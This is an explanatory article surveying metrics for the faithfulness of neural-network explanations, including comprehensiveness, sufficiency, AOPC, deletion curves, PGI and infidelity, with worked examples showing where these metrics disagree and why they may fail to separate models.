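# Explanation-quality metrics for neural networks: what they measure, where they disagree, and whether they separate models

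## What do explanation-quality metrics try to measure?

Explanation-quality metrics are scores for how well an explanation of a neural network matches what the network does. A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label, through millions or billions of arithmetic steps, and a person can learn very little from reading them. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) therefore build methods that produce explanations, which are accounts of what in the input or inside the network produced a given output. Two methods often give different explanations of the same output, and usually no correct explanation is known, so researchers use metrics to try to choose between them.

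### One prediction and several explanations of it

*ferret* (Attanasio, Pastor and colleagues, 2022) presents a software library that runs explanation methods side by side. In the paper's demonstration, a sentiment classifier given the sentence "Great movie for a great nap!" assigned a probability of 0.92 to Positive, 0.06 to Neutral and 0.01 to Negative. Most people would read the sentence as an insult, so it is useful to know why the classifier rated it Positive.

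That 0.92 is the model score, the number an explanation has to account for. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, define it as a real number derived from the model that rises with the model's support for the output. For a classifier, it is the probability of the predicted class or that class's logit (the raw value before the network converts its outputs into probabilities). The class stays fixed when the input changes, so if someone deletes "nap", the new score is the new probability of Positive, even if the classifier now predicts another label.

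An attribution is a list of numbers, one per input feature, for how much each feature contributed to the output. Here the features are words and punctuation marks. Three of the methods in the library gave these attributions for the label Positive:

| Feature | SHAP | LIME | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great | 0.35 | −0.07 | 0.12 |
| movie | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.17 |
| for | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| a | 0.06 | −0.01 | 0.04 |
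| great | 0.35 | −0.24 | 0.14 |
| nap | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| ! | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

SHAP averages a word's effect over many combinations of present and absent words, and it credits both uses of "great" for the Positive label. LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the sentence. The two explanations cannot both be right about the same classifier, because LIME counts the second "great" against Positive and ranks "nap" as the strongest support for it.

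The last column comes from the input gradient. For an input x = (x₁, …, x_d) and a model score s, the input gradient is the list of partial derivatives (∂s/∂x₁, …, ∂s/∂x_d). Each entry is the rate at which the score changes when one input number changes slightly and the others stay fixed. A language model represents each word as a vector of numbers, so a gradient method must also reduce the derivatives for each word to a single number. The input gradient describes only the effect of small changes. Deleting "nap" is a large change, so a word with a large gradient may have little effect on the score when it is deleted.

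A rationale is a subset of the features, identified as the basis of the output. It is cruder than an attribution because it has no weights. The usual way to get one from an attribution is to keep the k highest features. With k = 2, SHAP yields "Great" and "great", while the gradient yields "nap" and "movie". People can also mark rationales. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) assembles seven text datasets in which annotators had highlighted the snippets that support each label.

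Attributions and rationales both highlight parts of the input. Other explanations describe internal features, which are patterns in the activations, the numbers that one layer of a network passes to the next. These features are often directions in the space of activations. In the sentiment classifier, one might look for a direction along which the activations move whenever a text contains praise, and another for sarcasm. Sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to represent activations using a few features out of many, can help find such directions.

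### Faithful explanations and convincing ones

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's own reasoning, from plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. For the sentence "Great movie for a great nap!", an explanation that names "nap" would be plausible, because people would probably point to that word as the one that turns the praise into a joke. It would be unfaithful if the classifier had reacted only to "great". Attanasio and colleagues took the SHAP explanation as evidence that "great" pushes this classifier towards Positive whatever the context. If they are right, the explanation is useful because it shows that the classifier had a bad reason for its prediction.

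Jacovi and Goldberg worry about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and believes the explanation shows how the model reasoned. A persuasive but wrong explanation may then be the worst case, because the judge acts on it.

Testing whether explanations improve people's task performance doesn't establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the highlighted content words and perform better, even though none of the highlights reflect the model's reasoning. They conclude that human judgement measures plausibility and should not be used to test faithfulness. The same applies to human-marked rationales, since an explanation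 of a wrong prediction ought to look wrong.

On real data, too, the explanation method that does better on one property can do worse on the other. DeYoung and colleagues compared several ways of scoring words, including LIME and attention weights, which set how much each word contributes to the network's later computation. They measured agreement with the human rationales and also comprehensiveness, which is how much the model's score drops when the words an explanation marks as important are removed. On five of the seven datasets, attention agreed better with the annotators than LIME did, but LIME had higher comprehensiveness, though on one of the five both comprehensiveness scores were close to zero. On the other two datasets, LIME did better on both measures, so the two properties do not always conflict.

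Plausibility one can measure by asking people. Faithfulness has no such direct test, because a researcher who already knew the model's reasoning would not need the explanation. Metrics test something that ought to follow from faithfulness instead. Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind the tests in use:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
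- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and the parts contribute independently.

Tests that erase words assume that each part of the input contributes independently, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg decline to endorse. In the nap sentence, for example, "nap" affects a competent reader only by changing what "great" means, so the two words' contributions are not independent.

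They also argue that faithfulness should be judged by degree, not as a yes-or-no matter. An explanation is an approximation and loses information, so a determined critic will find a counterexample to any method. Metrics measure degrees of faithfulness, but they can disagree. Shanklin and colleagues argue that "accurately reflects the model's behaviour" does not specify which changed inputs to compare with the original, which response counts in the explanation's favour, or how to combine the comparisons into one number. They prove that three established metrics can each reverse another's ranking of the same two explanations.

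### Reliability and validity

A metric is reliable if it gives consistent results and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) state that a metric must be reliable to be valid, but that reliability alone is not enough. For example, a metric that scored explanations by their word count would be perfectly reliable but would not measure faithfulness.

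The demonstration by Attanasio and colleagues includes a small example of this, which they don't discuss. A variant of integrated gradients (which adds up input gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one) got the best score on one metric, a rank correlation with the effects of deleting single words. It also got what looks like the worst possible score on sufficiency, the drop in the model score when only the important words remain. All seven of its attributions were negative, and the library discards words with negative attributions before it computes comprehensiveness and sufficiency, so there was nothing left to remove or keep. The printed sufficiency is 1.00, but the model's probability was 0.92 and can't fall by more than that, so 1.00 is presumably a default value for an empty rationale. It would be the same on every run, and it reflects a convention in the software.

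Testing validity properly requires explanations known to be correct. Tomsett and colleagues tried to construct images for which they knew the right answer, but this limited them to very simple models, and the results did not match those from more complex ones. So they tested reliability instead, using tools from psychology. In their analogy, the network is the person being tested, each explanation method is a test, and each image is a rater who administers all the tests. If the raters disagree about which test gives the highest score, the metric's scores on some images do not reliably predict which method will score highest on another. They found that common metrics for image explanations can be unreliable in this sense.

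Psychologists have also refined the idea of validity. *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the joint handbook of three American professional bodies (AERA, APA and NCME), attaches validity to an interpretation of test scores for a particular use, not to the test itself. For example, evidence that a mathematics test places students in suitable courses does not justify using the same scores to judge their teachers. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies this view to machine learning by requiring anyone who draws a conclusion from a benchmark score to specify that conclusion and the conditions under which it would follow.

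### What people use the scores for

Explanation metrics have at least three uses, and they call for different evidence.

Papers on explanation methods most often compare several methods on one model. DeYoung and colleagues ran attention, gradients and LIME on the same movie-review classifier, with the same reviews and the same way of removing words. They got comprehensiveness scores of 0.129, 0.142 and 0.187, against 0.058 when words were scored at random. If the classifier is unusually sensitive to missing words, that affects every method in the comparison.

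The person affected by a decision, by contrast, needs the explanation of that particular decision to be right. When a US lender refuses a loan, it must by law send the applicant a notice with the principal reasons, and Shanklin and colleagues discuss proposals to generate such notices with explanation methods. A good average score for the method does not guarantee that each notice is right. If ninety explanations in a hundred score 0.8 and ten score 0.1, the average is still 0.73, but ten applicants have been misled. For this reason, Tomsett and colleagues separate the fidelity of a method from the fidelity of an individual explanation. They note that existing metrics assess methods, although users often care about the individual case.

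Researchers also use these metrics to rank models. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) found eleven studies at leading conferences and journals that compare models by AOPC, the average drop in a model's score as input features are removed one by one in a given order. Such studies conclude, for instance, that a training technique makes a network easier to explain faithfully. Other studies compare models by their internal features. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) compares six vision models by the median interpretability score of their features, and *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) reports large differences between common pre-trained networks on computed scores such as "clarity".

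Evidence for one of these uses does not carry over to the others. Edin and colleagues found that, on a single dataset, the highest AOPC that any ordering of the words could reach averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. A score of 0.25 is therefore nearly perfect for the first model and poor for the second. When they rescaled each score to the range possible for that model and input, the ranking of models could change radically, but the ranking of explanation methods on a given model largely held. AOPC may therefore be suitable for choosing an explanation method but misleading for choosing between models.

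A metric can also fail to separate models because it responds too little to the differences between them. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) studies models that make nearly the same predictions by different internal means (a "Rashomon set"). For example, one linear model in such a set might have weights of 0.7 and 0.3 on its two inputs, and another might have weights of 0.5 and 0.3. Six common metrics compare an explanation with the true weights using only signs and rank order. They can therefore identify an explanation that puts the inputs in the wrong order, but they give any particular explanation the same score for both models.

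SemanticLens scores had correlations above 0.74 with human judgements in its developers' user studies. This suggests that the scores measure how features look to people, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. Agreement with human raters does not show whether a difference in two networks' scores reflects a real difference between the networks.

### A crowded field with loose names

*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) gives the best count of existing metrics. This systematic review considered 1,459 papers, screened 866 in full and kept 362 that proposed a metric or a variant of one. It sorted the metrics into 41 groups. Faithfulness, which the review calls fidelity, is the most common target. Eighteen groups target it directly and 3 more do so in part, while 12 target plausibility. One group, in which the explanation determines which features to perturb,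 has 75 references, while eight groups have only one each. Twenty-five groups apply to attributions, but only 6 have direct support in the literature for explanations built on internal concepts. Few metrics come with a threshold for a good score, and the review did not test the metrics against one another.

Three families of metrics matter most for comparing models. Removal scores, such as comprehensiveness, measure how much the model's score changes when features are removed from the input. Correlation and gradient scores measure how well an explanation's values track the model's responses or its gradients. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors, and researchers apply it to internal features to assess whether two networks represent the same things. No single paper defines all three. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) covers both removal scores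 and rank correlations, and the review's online catalogue, hosted by DFKI (the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence), groups correlation scores with squared-error scores.

The same term can mean different things in different papers, or even within one. Jacovi and Goldberg use "faithfulness" for a general property, while Tomsett and colleagues tested a specific correlation metric of that name. DeYoung and colleagues use "comprehensive" in two senses. They call a human rationale comprehensive if it marks all the supporting evidence, but they score a model's rationale for comprehensiveness by removing it from the input and measuring the change in the model's confidence. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) modifies this score by taking the absolute value of the change, so an increase in confidence counts as much as a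 decrease. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) describes comprehensiveness as a check that the low-weighted features are unnecessary, which is closer to what DeYoung and colleagues call sufficiency.

Papers that use cosine similarity apply the same formula to different kinds of vectors. In *What Survives Distillation?* (2026), the vectors represent layers of GPT-2, a twelve-layer language model, and DistilGPT-2, a six-layer model trained to imitate it. *Can we Agree?* (2023) compares attribution vectors, so a high cosine means that the attributions for two models highlight the same input features, regardless of what happens inside the models. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (2020) compares gradients for two different examples and uses a high cosine to choose which example to show the user as the explanation.

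## What do comprehensiveness and other removal scores compute?

Removal scores change the input and run the model again. Common scores differ in which features they alter, whether they test one set of features or a whole ranking, and how they combine the model's outputs into a single number.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Let s(x) be the model score on the input x, and let R be a rationale. For the ERASER benchmark, DeYoung and colleagues define two scores:

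- comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)
- sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

High comprehensiveness means the model's confidence fell when the rationale was removed, so the prediction depended on it. Low sufficiency means the rationale alone nearly reproduces the original score. The name "sufficiency" is confusing because a high value means the rationale was insufficient. Some later papers reverse the sign.

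A good rationale should do well on both, but the two scores can prefer different rationales. Shanklin and colleagues construct a model with four yes-or-no features to show this. Rescaled so that the full input scores 1.0, the model gives these results for two rationales:

| Rationale | Score without it | Score on it alone | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
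| {x₂, x₃} | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| {x₃, x₄} | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.70 |

Comprehensiveness favours {x₃, x₄} and sufficiency favours {x₂, x₃}. Neither score is wrong, because removing {x₃, x₄} reduces the model's output more, but keeping only {x₂, x₃} preserves more of it.

Both scores can also be negative. On MultiRC, one of ERASER's reading-comprehension datasets, LIME's rationales had an average sufficiency of −0.079. On average, the model assigned its answer a higher probability when given only the selected words than when given the whole passage.

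To score an attribution, DeYoung and colleagues first select the k tokens (words or pieces of words) with the highest attribution scores, where k is the average length of the human rationales in that dataset. The test therefore removes about as much text as a person would highlight.

### AOPC, step by step

A single value of k ignores the order of the features within the rationale and outside it. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, introduced a score for the whole ranking, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

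AOPC = 1/(L+1) × Σ [s(x) − s(x⁽ᵏ⁾)], summed from k = 0 to L

Here x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the input with the k highest-ranked features removed, and L is the number of removals. A high value means the score falls early, so the explanation gave high ranks to the features the model relies on.

Edin and colleagues give a linear model small enough to work through by hand. Its score is 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄, the input is (1, 1, 1, 1), and removing a feature sets it to 0. The correct attributions are the four weights. The procedure ranks the features, removes them one at a time without putting any back, records the score after each removal, and averages the drops.

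| Removed so far | Model score | Drop from the original |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| x₄ | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| x₄, x₂ | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| x₄, x₂, x₁ | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| all four | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The drops add up to 3.0. Edin and colleagues average over the four removals and get 0.75. The formula above also counts the starting row, where the drop is always zero, so it divides by five and gives 0.60.

A perfect explanation of this model therefore scores 0.75, not 1. A random order would average 0.625, because each removal would take away a quarter of the score on average. The two scores differ by only 0.125 for this model, so an AOPC is hard to interpret without its random baseline.

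Edin and colleagues compute sufficiency with the same procedure but remove the lowest-ranked features first. The drops are 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0, which average 0.50. This uses the same altered inputs as the ERASER definition, since removing the three lowest-ranked features is the same as keeping only the top one.

In the original image experiments, Samek and colleagues ranked blocks of 9 × 9 pixels and overwrote them with random values. They stopped after 100 blocks, or 15.7% of the image, because they cared only about the order of the most relevant regions. DeYoung and colleagues adapted the method to text by computing comprehensiveness and sufficiency for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens, then averaging each score over the five levels.

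### Deletion and insertion curves

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) measures deletion by plotting the model's score against the fraction of pixels removed and taking the area under the curve. A low area is good because it means the score dropped sharply after only a few pixels were removed. Insertion starts from a blurred copy of the image, restores the pixels in order of importance, and again takes the area under the curve. Here a high area is good because it means a few top-ranked pixels were enough to restore the prediction.

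For the linear model above, the deletion curve passes through 1.0, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.0. Joining these points with straight lines gives an area under the curve of 0.375, compared with 0.5 for a random order. Restoring the features from zero in the same order gives an insertion area of 0.625. Deletion measures nearly the same thing as AOPC, since subtracting the deletion area from the original score also gives an average drop. The two differ in how they weight the first and last steps and in how they fill in the missing pixels.

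*Are Objective Explanatory Evaluation metrics Trustworthy?* (2024) describes deletion as a test of whether the pixels are necessary and insertion as a test of whether they are sufficient. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that deletion gives better scores to sharp, concentrated importance maps, and insertion to maps that spread importance widely. This would explain why the spread-out maps from the RISE method do best on insertion, while the paper's own, sharper maps do best on deletion. The paper treats deletion as the better test because the early deletion steps stay close to the real image, whereas insertion in the paper's experiments starts from a black image.

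### Prediction gaps: PGI and PGU

The scores so far take features away completely. *OpenXAI* (2022), a benchmark for explanations of models on tabular data such as credit records, adds a small amount of random noise to them instead. It uses two scores, where x′ is the noisy input and the average runs over many draws of the noise:

- PGI (prediction gap on important features) = average of |s(x) − s(x′)|, with noise on the top k features only
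- PGU (prediction gap on unimportant features) = average of |s(x) − s(x′)|, with noise on all the other features

The benchmark reports the area under each score's curve as k varies. A high PGI means the model's prediction depends on the features that the explanation ranks highest, while a high PGU is bad because it means the prediction depends on features ranked low. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022) had used the idea behind PGU under the name "prediction gap fidelity".

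Adding small noise to features can rank them differently from removing them. Suppose a model's score is 0.3x₁ + 0.1x₂ and the input is (1, 5). Equal amounts of noise change the score three times as much through x₁ as through x₂, so PGI with k = 1 is higher for an explanation that ranks x₁ first. Setting x₁ to 0 lowers the score by 0.3, while setting x₂ to 0 lowers it by 0.5, so comprehensiveness is higher for an explanation that ranks x₂ first.

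In *OpenXAI*, gradient explanations for a logistic regression on a home-equity credit dataset matched the order of the model's coefficients exactly and had a PGI of 0.076. SHAP had only 0.045, close to the 0.039 for random explanations. Unlike a coefficient, a SHAP value depends on how far an applicant's value lies from a typical one. SHAP probably scored low because PGI changes each feature only slightly and so doesn't measure the effect of that distance.

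The size of the noise also affects PGI. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) considers a model that outputs 1 whenever x₁ is above zero and ignores x₂, at the input (2, 2). An explanation that names x₂ is wrong, and its PGI at k = 1 is 0. The correct explanation names x₁, but Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 almost never pushes x₁ below zero, so its PGI is only about 0.00003. With a standard deviation of 2, it rises to 0.16. The paper finds that PGI remains unstable even with wide perturbations.

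For text, *In-Context Explainers* (2023) deletes words instead of adding noise, so at a given k, its versions of PGI and PGU are the absolute values of comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

### The same rationale under OR and AND

For example, two models might each take two features, x₁ and x₂. The first outputs 1 if at least one feature is 1, and the second outputs 1 only if both are. The input is (1, 1), the rationale is {x₁}, and removing a feature sets it to 0.

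For the OR model, removing x₁ leaves (0, 1) and the output is still 1, so comprehensiveness is 1 − 1 = 0, the worst value. Keeping only x₁ leaves (1, 0) and the output is again 1, so sufficiency is 0, the best value. For the AND model, both altered inputs give 0, so comprehensiveness is 1, the best value, and sufficiency is 1, the worst.

| Rationale | OR: comprehensiveness | OR: sufficiency | AND: comprehensiveness | AND: sufficiency |
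|---|---|---|---|---|
| {x₁} | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| {x₁, x₂} | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| empty | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The rationale {x₁} contains one of the two relevant features in both models, but its scores differ because the OR model needs only one of those features and the AND model needs both. In the OR model, comprehensiveness gives {x₁} the same score as an empty rationale, because the other feature is enough to preserve the output when x₁ is removed. In the AND model, sufficiency gives {x₁} the same score as an empty rationale, because x₁ alone is not enough to produce the output. This is a good reason to report both scores.

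Averaging over a ranking reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. If an explanation ranks x₁ first and x₂ second, the drops are 0 and 1 for the OR model and 1 and 1 for the AND model, so the averages are 0.5 and 1. No other ranking gives a higher average for either model.

Real text contains both patterns. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, describe a Wikipedia comment with two insults, of which the human rationale covered only the first. Its comprehensiveness was 0.001, because the second insult was enough for the classifier to detect an attack. Its sufficiency was perfect. (Carton and colleagues reverse the sign of sufficiency, so their printed value is 1.0.)

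Another of their examples resembles the AND model. The model had to decide whether "The man is laying down" contradicts a sentence about a man sitting on a couch. Its confidence collapsed when the human rationale was removed, giving a comprehensiveness of 0.999, but the rationale alone restored almost none of that confidence. Carton and colleagues count this as a failure of the metric because, they argue, the rationale is sufficient and the model had not learned the rule that connects the words. That criticism seems too harsh, because a faithfulness score should reflect whether the model needed other words to reach its answer.

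The harmless comment "makes sense. have a good one." is a more awkward case for sufficiency. The classifier predicts "no attack" even for an empty text, so an empty rationale gets a nearly perfect sufficiency score. Its comprehensiveness is 0 because no words are removed and the prediction stays the same.

### Choices that move the result

Two people can score the same explanation of the same prediction and get different numbers, because the definitions leave several choices open.

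Changing the number of features removed can reverse the ranking of two explanations. Suppose a model's output is 0.7 × (x₁ OR x₂) + 0.3x₃, with all three features present. Explanation A ranks the features x₃, x₁, x₂, and explanation B ranks them x₁, x₂, x₃. Removing the top feature lowers the output by 0.3 for A and 0 for B, so A scores higher. Removing the top two lowers it by 0.3 for A and 0.7 for B, so B scores higher.

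Averaging over several sizes avoids choosing a single k but requires choosing weights. Averaged equally over one, two and three removals, B scores slightly higher than A, 0.57 to 0.53. If the first removal counts twice, A scores higher, 0.475 to 0.425. The ERASER cut-offs also give more weight to small sets, since three of the five cover no more than a tenth of the text. Their effect also depends on input length. In ERASER's movie reviews, which average 774 tokens, 1% is about eight tokens. In e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs averaging 16 tokens, both 1% and 5% are less than one token, so the result depends on how the software rounds.

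Comprehensiveness can be positive when computed on logits and negative when computed on probabilities. Suppose a two-class model gives logits of 5 and 3, so the probability of the first class is 0.88. Removing a rationale changes the logits to 4 and 1. The first class's logit has fallen by 1, but its probability has risen to 0.95 because the other class's logit fell by 2. Comprehensiveness is therefore 1 on logits and −0.07 on probabilities. Probabilities also compress changes near certainty. In a two-class model, a 0.09 fall in probability changes the difference between the logits by 2.4 if it is from 0.99 to 0.90, but by less than 0.4 if it is from 0.60 to 0.51.

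Attributions can be negative, so a user must decide whether to rank features by signed value or by absolute value. In the nap sentence, LIME's top feature is "nap" by signed value but the second "great" by absolute value. This choice can change comprehensiveness even when the attributions are exactly right. Suppose a model's score is 0.7 + 0.2x₁ − 0.3x₂, which equals 0.6 at (1, 1), where the correct attributions are 0.2 and −0.3. Ranking by signed value removes x₁ first, which gives a comprehensiveness of 0.2. Ranking by absolute value removes x₂ first, which raises the model's score to 0.9 and gives a comprehensiveness of −0.3, even though x₂ is the more influential feature.

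PGI would not penalise that explanation, because it takes the absolute change in the model score. Comprehensiveness and AOPC keep the sign, so they suit explanations meant to list the evidence for a prediction. An explanation meant to list whatever influenced the prediction, in either direction, needs an absolute measure.

A paper that reports only a comprehensiveness score of 0.4 omits most of these choices. None of them is a mistake in itself, but two scores are comparable only if they use the same ones.

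### The case for removal scores

The main argument for removal scores is that they test the model's own behaviour. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises a car partly from the road beneath it. A metric that compares the explanation with a box drawn around the car would penalise highlighting the road, even if the road influenced the classifier. Deletion rewards it, because removing the road lowers the classifier's score for the car.

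Nobody therefore has to label the correct explanation to compute these scores. Samek and colleagues did not even need the correct class of each image, since they tracked the score of whichever class the network predicted. The scores also require only the network's outputs, not its internals, and they apply to any explanation that picks out or ranks features. Computing comprehensiveness and sufficiency for one rationale takes two extra runs of the model.

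There is some evidence that removal scores pick up more than noise. In tests by DeYoung and colleagues on e-SNLI, LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.437, while random scores had 0.081. Samek and colleagues tested a method based on the size of the input gradient, using a scene classifier trained on one photo collection. On test images from the same collection, the method beat a random order, at least over the first removals. On images from a different collection, its AOPC curve fell below the random one. They suggest that the gradient describes small changes around images the network was not properly trained on. Looking at the heatmaps alone would not have measured this failure.

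Researchers still rely on these scores to support new methods. *CID* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2025) proposes a way to rank the features of medical records and cites better comprehensiveness and sufficiency as evidence that its rankings are more faithful. Strictly, such results show that removing the features a method ranks highly changes the model's output more. Whether the model also relies more on those features in the intact record depends on how natural the altered inputs are.

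## What do correlation and gradient scores compute?

Removal scores use an attribution only to decide which features to remove and in what order. Attributions of 0.35, 0.12 and 0.05 therefore get the same AOPC as 35, 0.2 and 0.1. Correlation scores also test the attribution values by comparing them with measured changes in the model's output. Gradient scores compare the values with the model's derivatives instead.

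### Four ways to test the numbers

Let φᵢ be the attribution of feature i, and let "x without S" be the input after someone replaces the features in the set S with a baseline value such as zero. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, removed one feature at a time and correlated the drops with the attributions:

single-feature faithfulness = correlation over i of φᵢ and s(x) − s(x without i)

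They used it to compare LIME and SHAP with their own network, which multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds up the results, and whose coefficients serve as its explanation. They could remove a feature by setting its coefficient to zero, without inventing a replacement value. The test probably favours the network's own explanation, because setting a coefficient to zero lowers the sum by exactly that feature's term. The other coefficients also depend on the input, but the test holds them fixed.

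Single removals miss what features do together. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, define a property for sets of any size n. An attribution satisfies sensitivity-n if, for every set S of n features,

sum of φᵢ over S = s(x) − s(x without S)

When S contains all the features, this property is called completeness and means that the attributions add up to the difference between the score on the input and the score on the baseline. Integrated gradients satisfies it by design. To measure how closely a method satisfies the equation for smaller sets, Ancona and colleagues drew 100 random sets of n features from each input, correlated the two sides of the equation, and averaged the correlation over a thousand inputs. They repeated this for n from one to about 80% of the features.

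Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, use the same comparison as a score for one explanation, with a free choice of baseline:

faithfulness correlation = correlation, over sets S of n features, of the sum of φᵢ over S and s(x) − s(x without S)

They also sample the sets and warn that the estimate may be inaccurate. An image from the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits has 784 pixels, which form more than 300,000 pairs. With 100 sampled sets, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.1, so a gap of a few hundredths between two explanations may be due to chance.

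Infidelity, from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, replaces the correlation with a squared error:

infidelity = average over I of [ (sum of Iᵢφᵢ) − (s(x) − s(x − I)) ]²

Here I is a random change to the input, and φᵢ is the predicted change in the score per unit of change in feature i. Lower values of the metric are better. The user chooses the type of change, such as setting some features to a baseline, adding noise or blanking out square patches of an image.

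### What correlation throws away

The difference is visible in the linear model from the previous section, 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄, at the input (1, 1, 1, 1). Each score below comes from setting the features to zero one at a time.

| Attributions | Faithfulness correlation | Infidelity | Infidelity after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4), correct | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 3, 1, 4), ten times too large | 1 | 6.075 | 0 |
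| (1.2, 1.3, 1.1, 1.4), each too large by 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.008 |
| (0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.4), first two swapped | 0.8 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

Correlation ignores both scale and offset. Even (−0.3, −0.2, −0.4, −0.1), which counts every feature against the output, gets a perfect 1. The offset has no effect because all the sets have the same size, so every sum shifts by the same amount. It would affect the score if the sets varied in size. Bhatt and colleagues introduce their score by requiring the change in output to be proportional to the summed attributions, but correlation tests only for a linear relationship, and the line need not pass through zero.

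Infidelity depends on both scale and offset. It therefore gives a better score to the explanation with two features swapped than to the one with the right order and a large offset, while correlation ranks them the other way round. In their experiments, however, Yeh and colleagues first multiplied each explanation by the constant that minimized its error, as in the last column, so their published infidelity scores don't depend on scale, although an offset still worsens them.

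Both scores can cause problems when used to compare models. Shanklin and colleagues note that the correlation is defined only if both lists vary. If removing any single feature leaves a model's output unchanged, the drops are all zero and the correlation is undefined.

Infidelity is always defined, but its units are the square of the model's output. If a second model has logits twice as large, with attributions to match, its infidelity is four times as high. Yeh and colleagues report that adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to fool it, makes gradient explanations more faithful. On MNIST, the gradient's infidelity was 2.42 for a regular network and 0.36 for an adversarially trained one. But SHAP's infidelity also fell, from 1.20 to 0.14, and that of the explanation optimised for low infidelity fell from 0.46 to 0.06. Infidelity fell by a factor of five to nine for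 all eight explanations they tried. One would expect this if the adversarially trained network's output simply changed less when the input changed. Relative to the optimised explanation, the gradient did slightly worse on the adversarially trained network.

### Interactions leave no correct answer

All four scores treat an explanation as a sum, which cannot describe features that interact. In the OR model from the previous section, removing either feature alone changes nothing, so sensitivity-1 requires φ₁ = φ₂ = 0. Sensitivity-2 requires φ₁ + φ₂ = 1, so no pair of values can satisfy both.

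The conflict is reversed for AND, where each attribution must be 1 but their sum must also be 1. Ancona and colleagues prove that an attribution must fail at n = 1 or n = 2 whenever the effect of removing two features together differs from the sum of their separate effects. Only interactions between features cause this failure, although they describe it as a consequence of nonlinearity. For example, the model x₁² + x₂² is nonlinear but has no interactions, so the attributions x₁² and x₂² satisfy every case exactly.

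The lowest possible infidelity for a model with interactions is therefore above zero. If the test removes x₁, x₂ or both with equal probability, the best attributions for the OR function are 1/3 each, with an infidelity of 0.11. SHAP attributes 1/2 to each feature, which gives an infidelity of 0.17. That doesn't make SHAP wrong, because the best attributions depend on how often the test removes each set of features. Yeh and colleagues prove that SHAP has the lowest possible infidelity under one particular weighting of the sets, and that the effects of single removals are optimal when the test removes one feature at a time.

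The choice of perturbations therefore partly determines which explanation scores best. When square patches were blanked out of MNIST digits, the explanation optimised for square patches had an infidelity of 0.46, compared with 1.20 for SHAP and 2.38 for the gradient multiplied by the input. Yeh and colleagues themselves say this is to be expected.

They also tested the explanations on people. They trained one network to recognise birds and frogs from the picture alone and another to use only a caption beside it, then asked 16 people to work out from the explanations which half of the image each network used. People were right 88% of the time with the explanation optimised for infidelity and 47% to 53% of the time with three gradient-based ones, which is no better than guessing. However, each figure rests on only 32 judgements. The optimised explanation was also made by blanking out the left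 or right half of the image, so it was built to answer the same question the participants were asked.

Ancona and colleagues found the same dependence in real networks. Attributions from single removals correlated best with the drops for very small sets, and the correlation fell steadily as the sets grew. Integrated gradients did better on large sets. In a shallow network that classified film reviews, all the methods reached almost the maximum correlation at nearly every set size, because the network treated each word almost independently of the others. The high correlation there is due at least as much to the model's simplicity as to the quality of the explanations.

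### Comparing an explanation with the model's gradient

"Gradient correlation" can mean either agreement between an explanation and the input gradient of the model it explains, or agreement between the gradients of two models.

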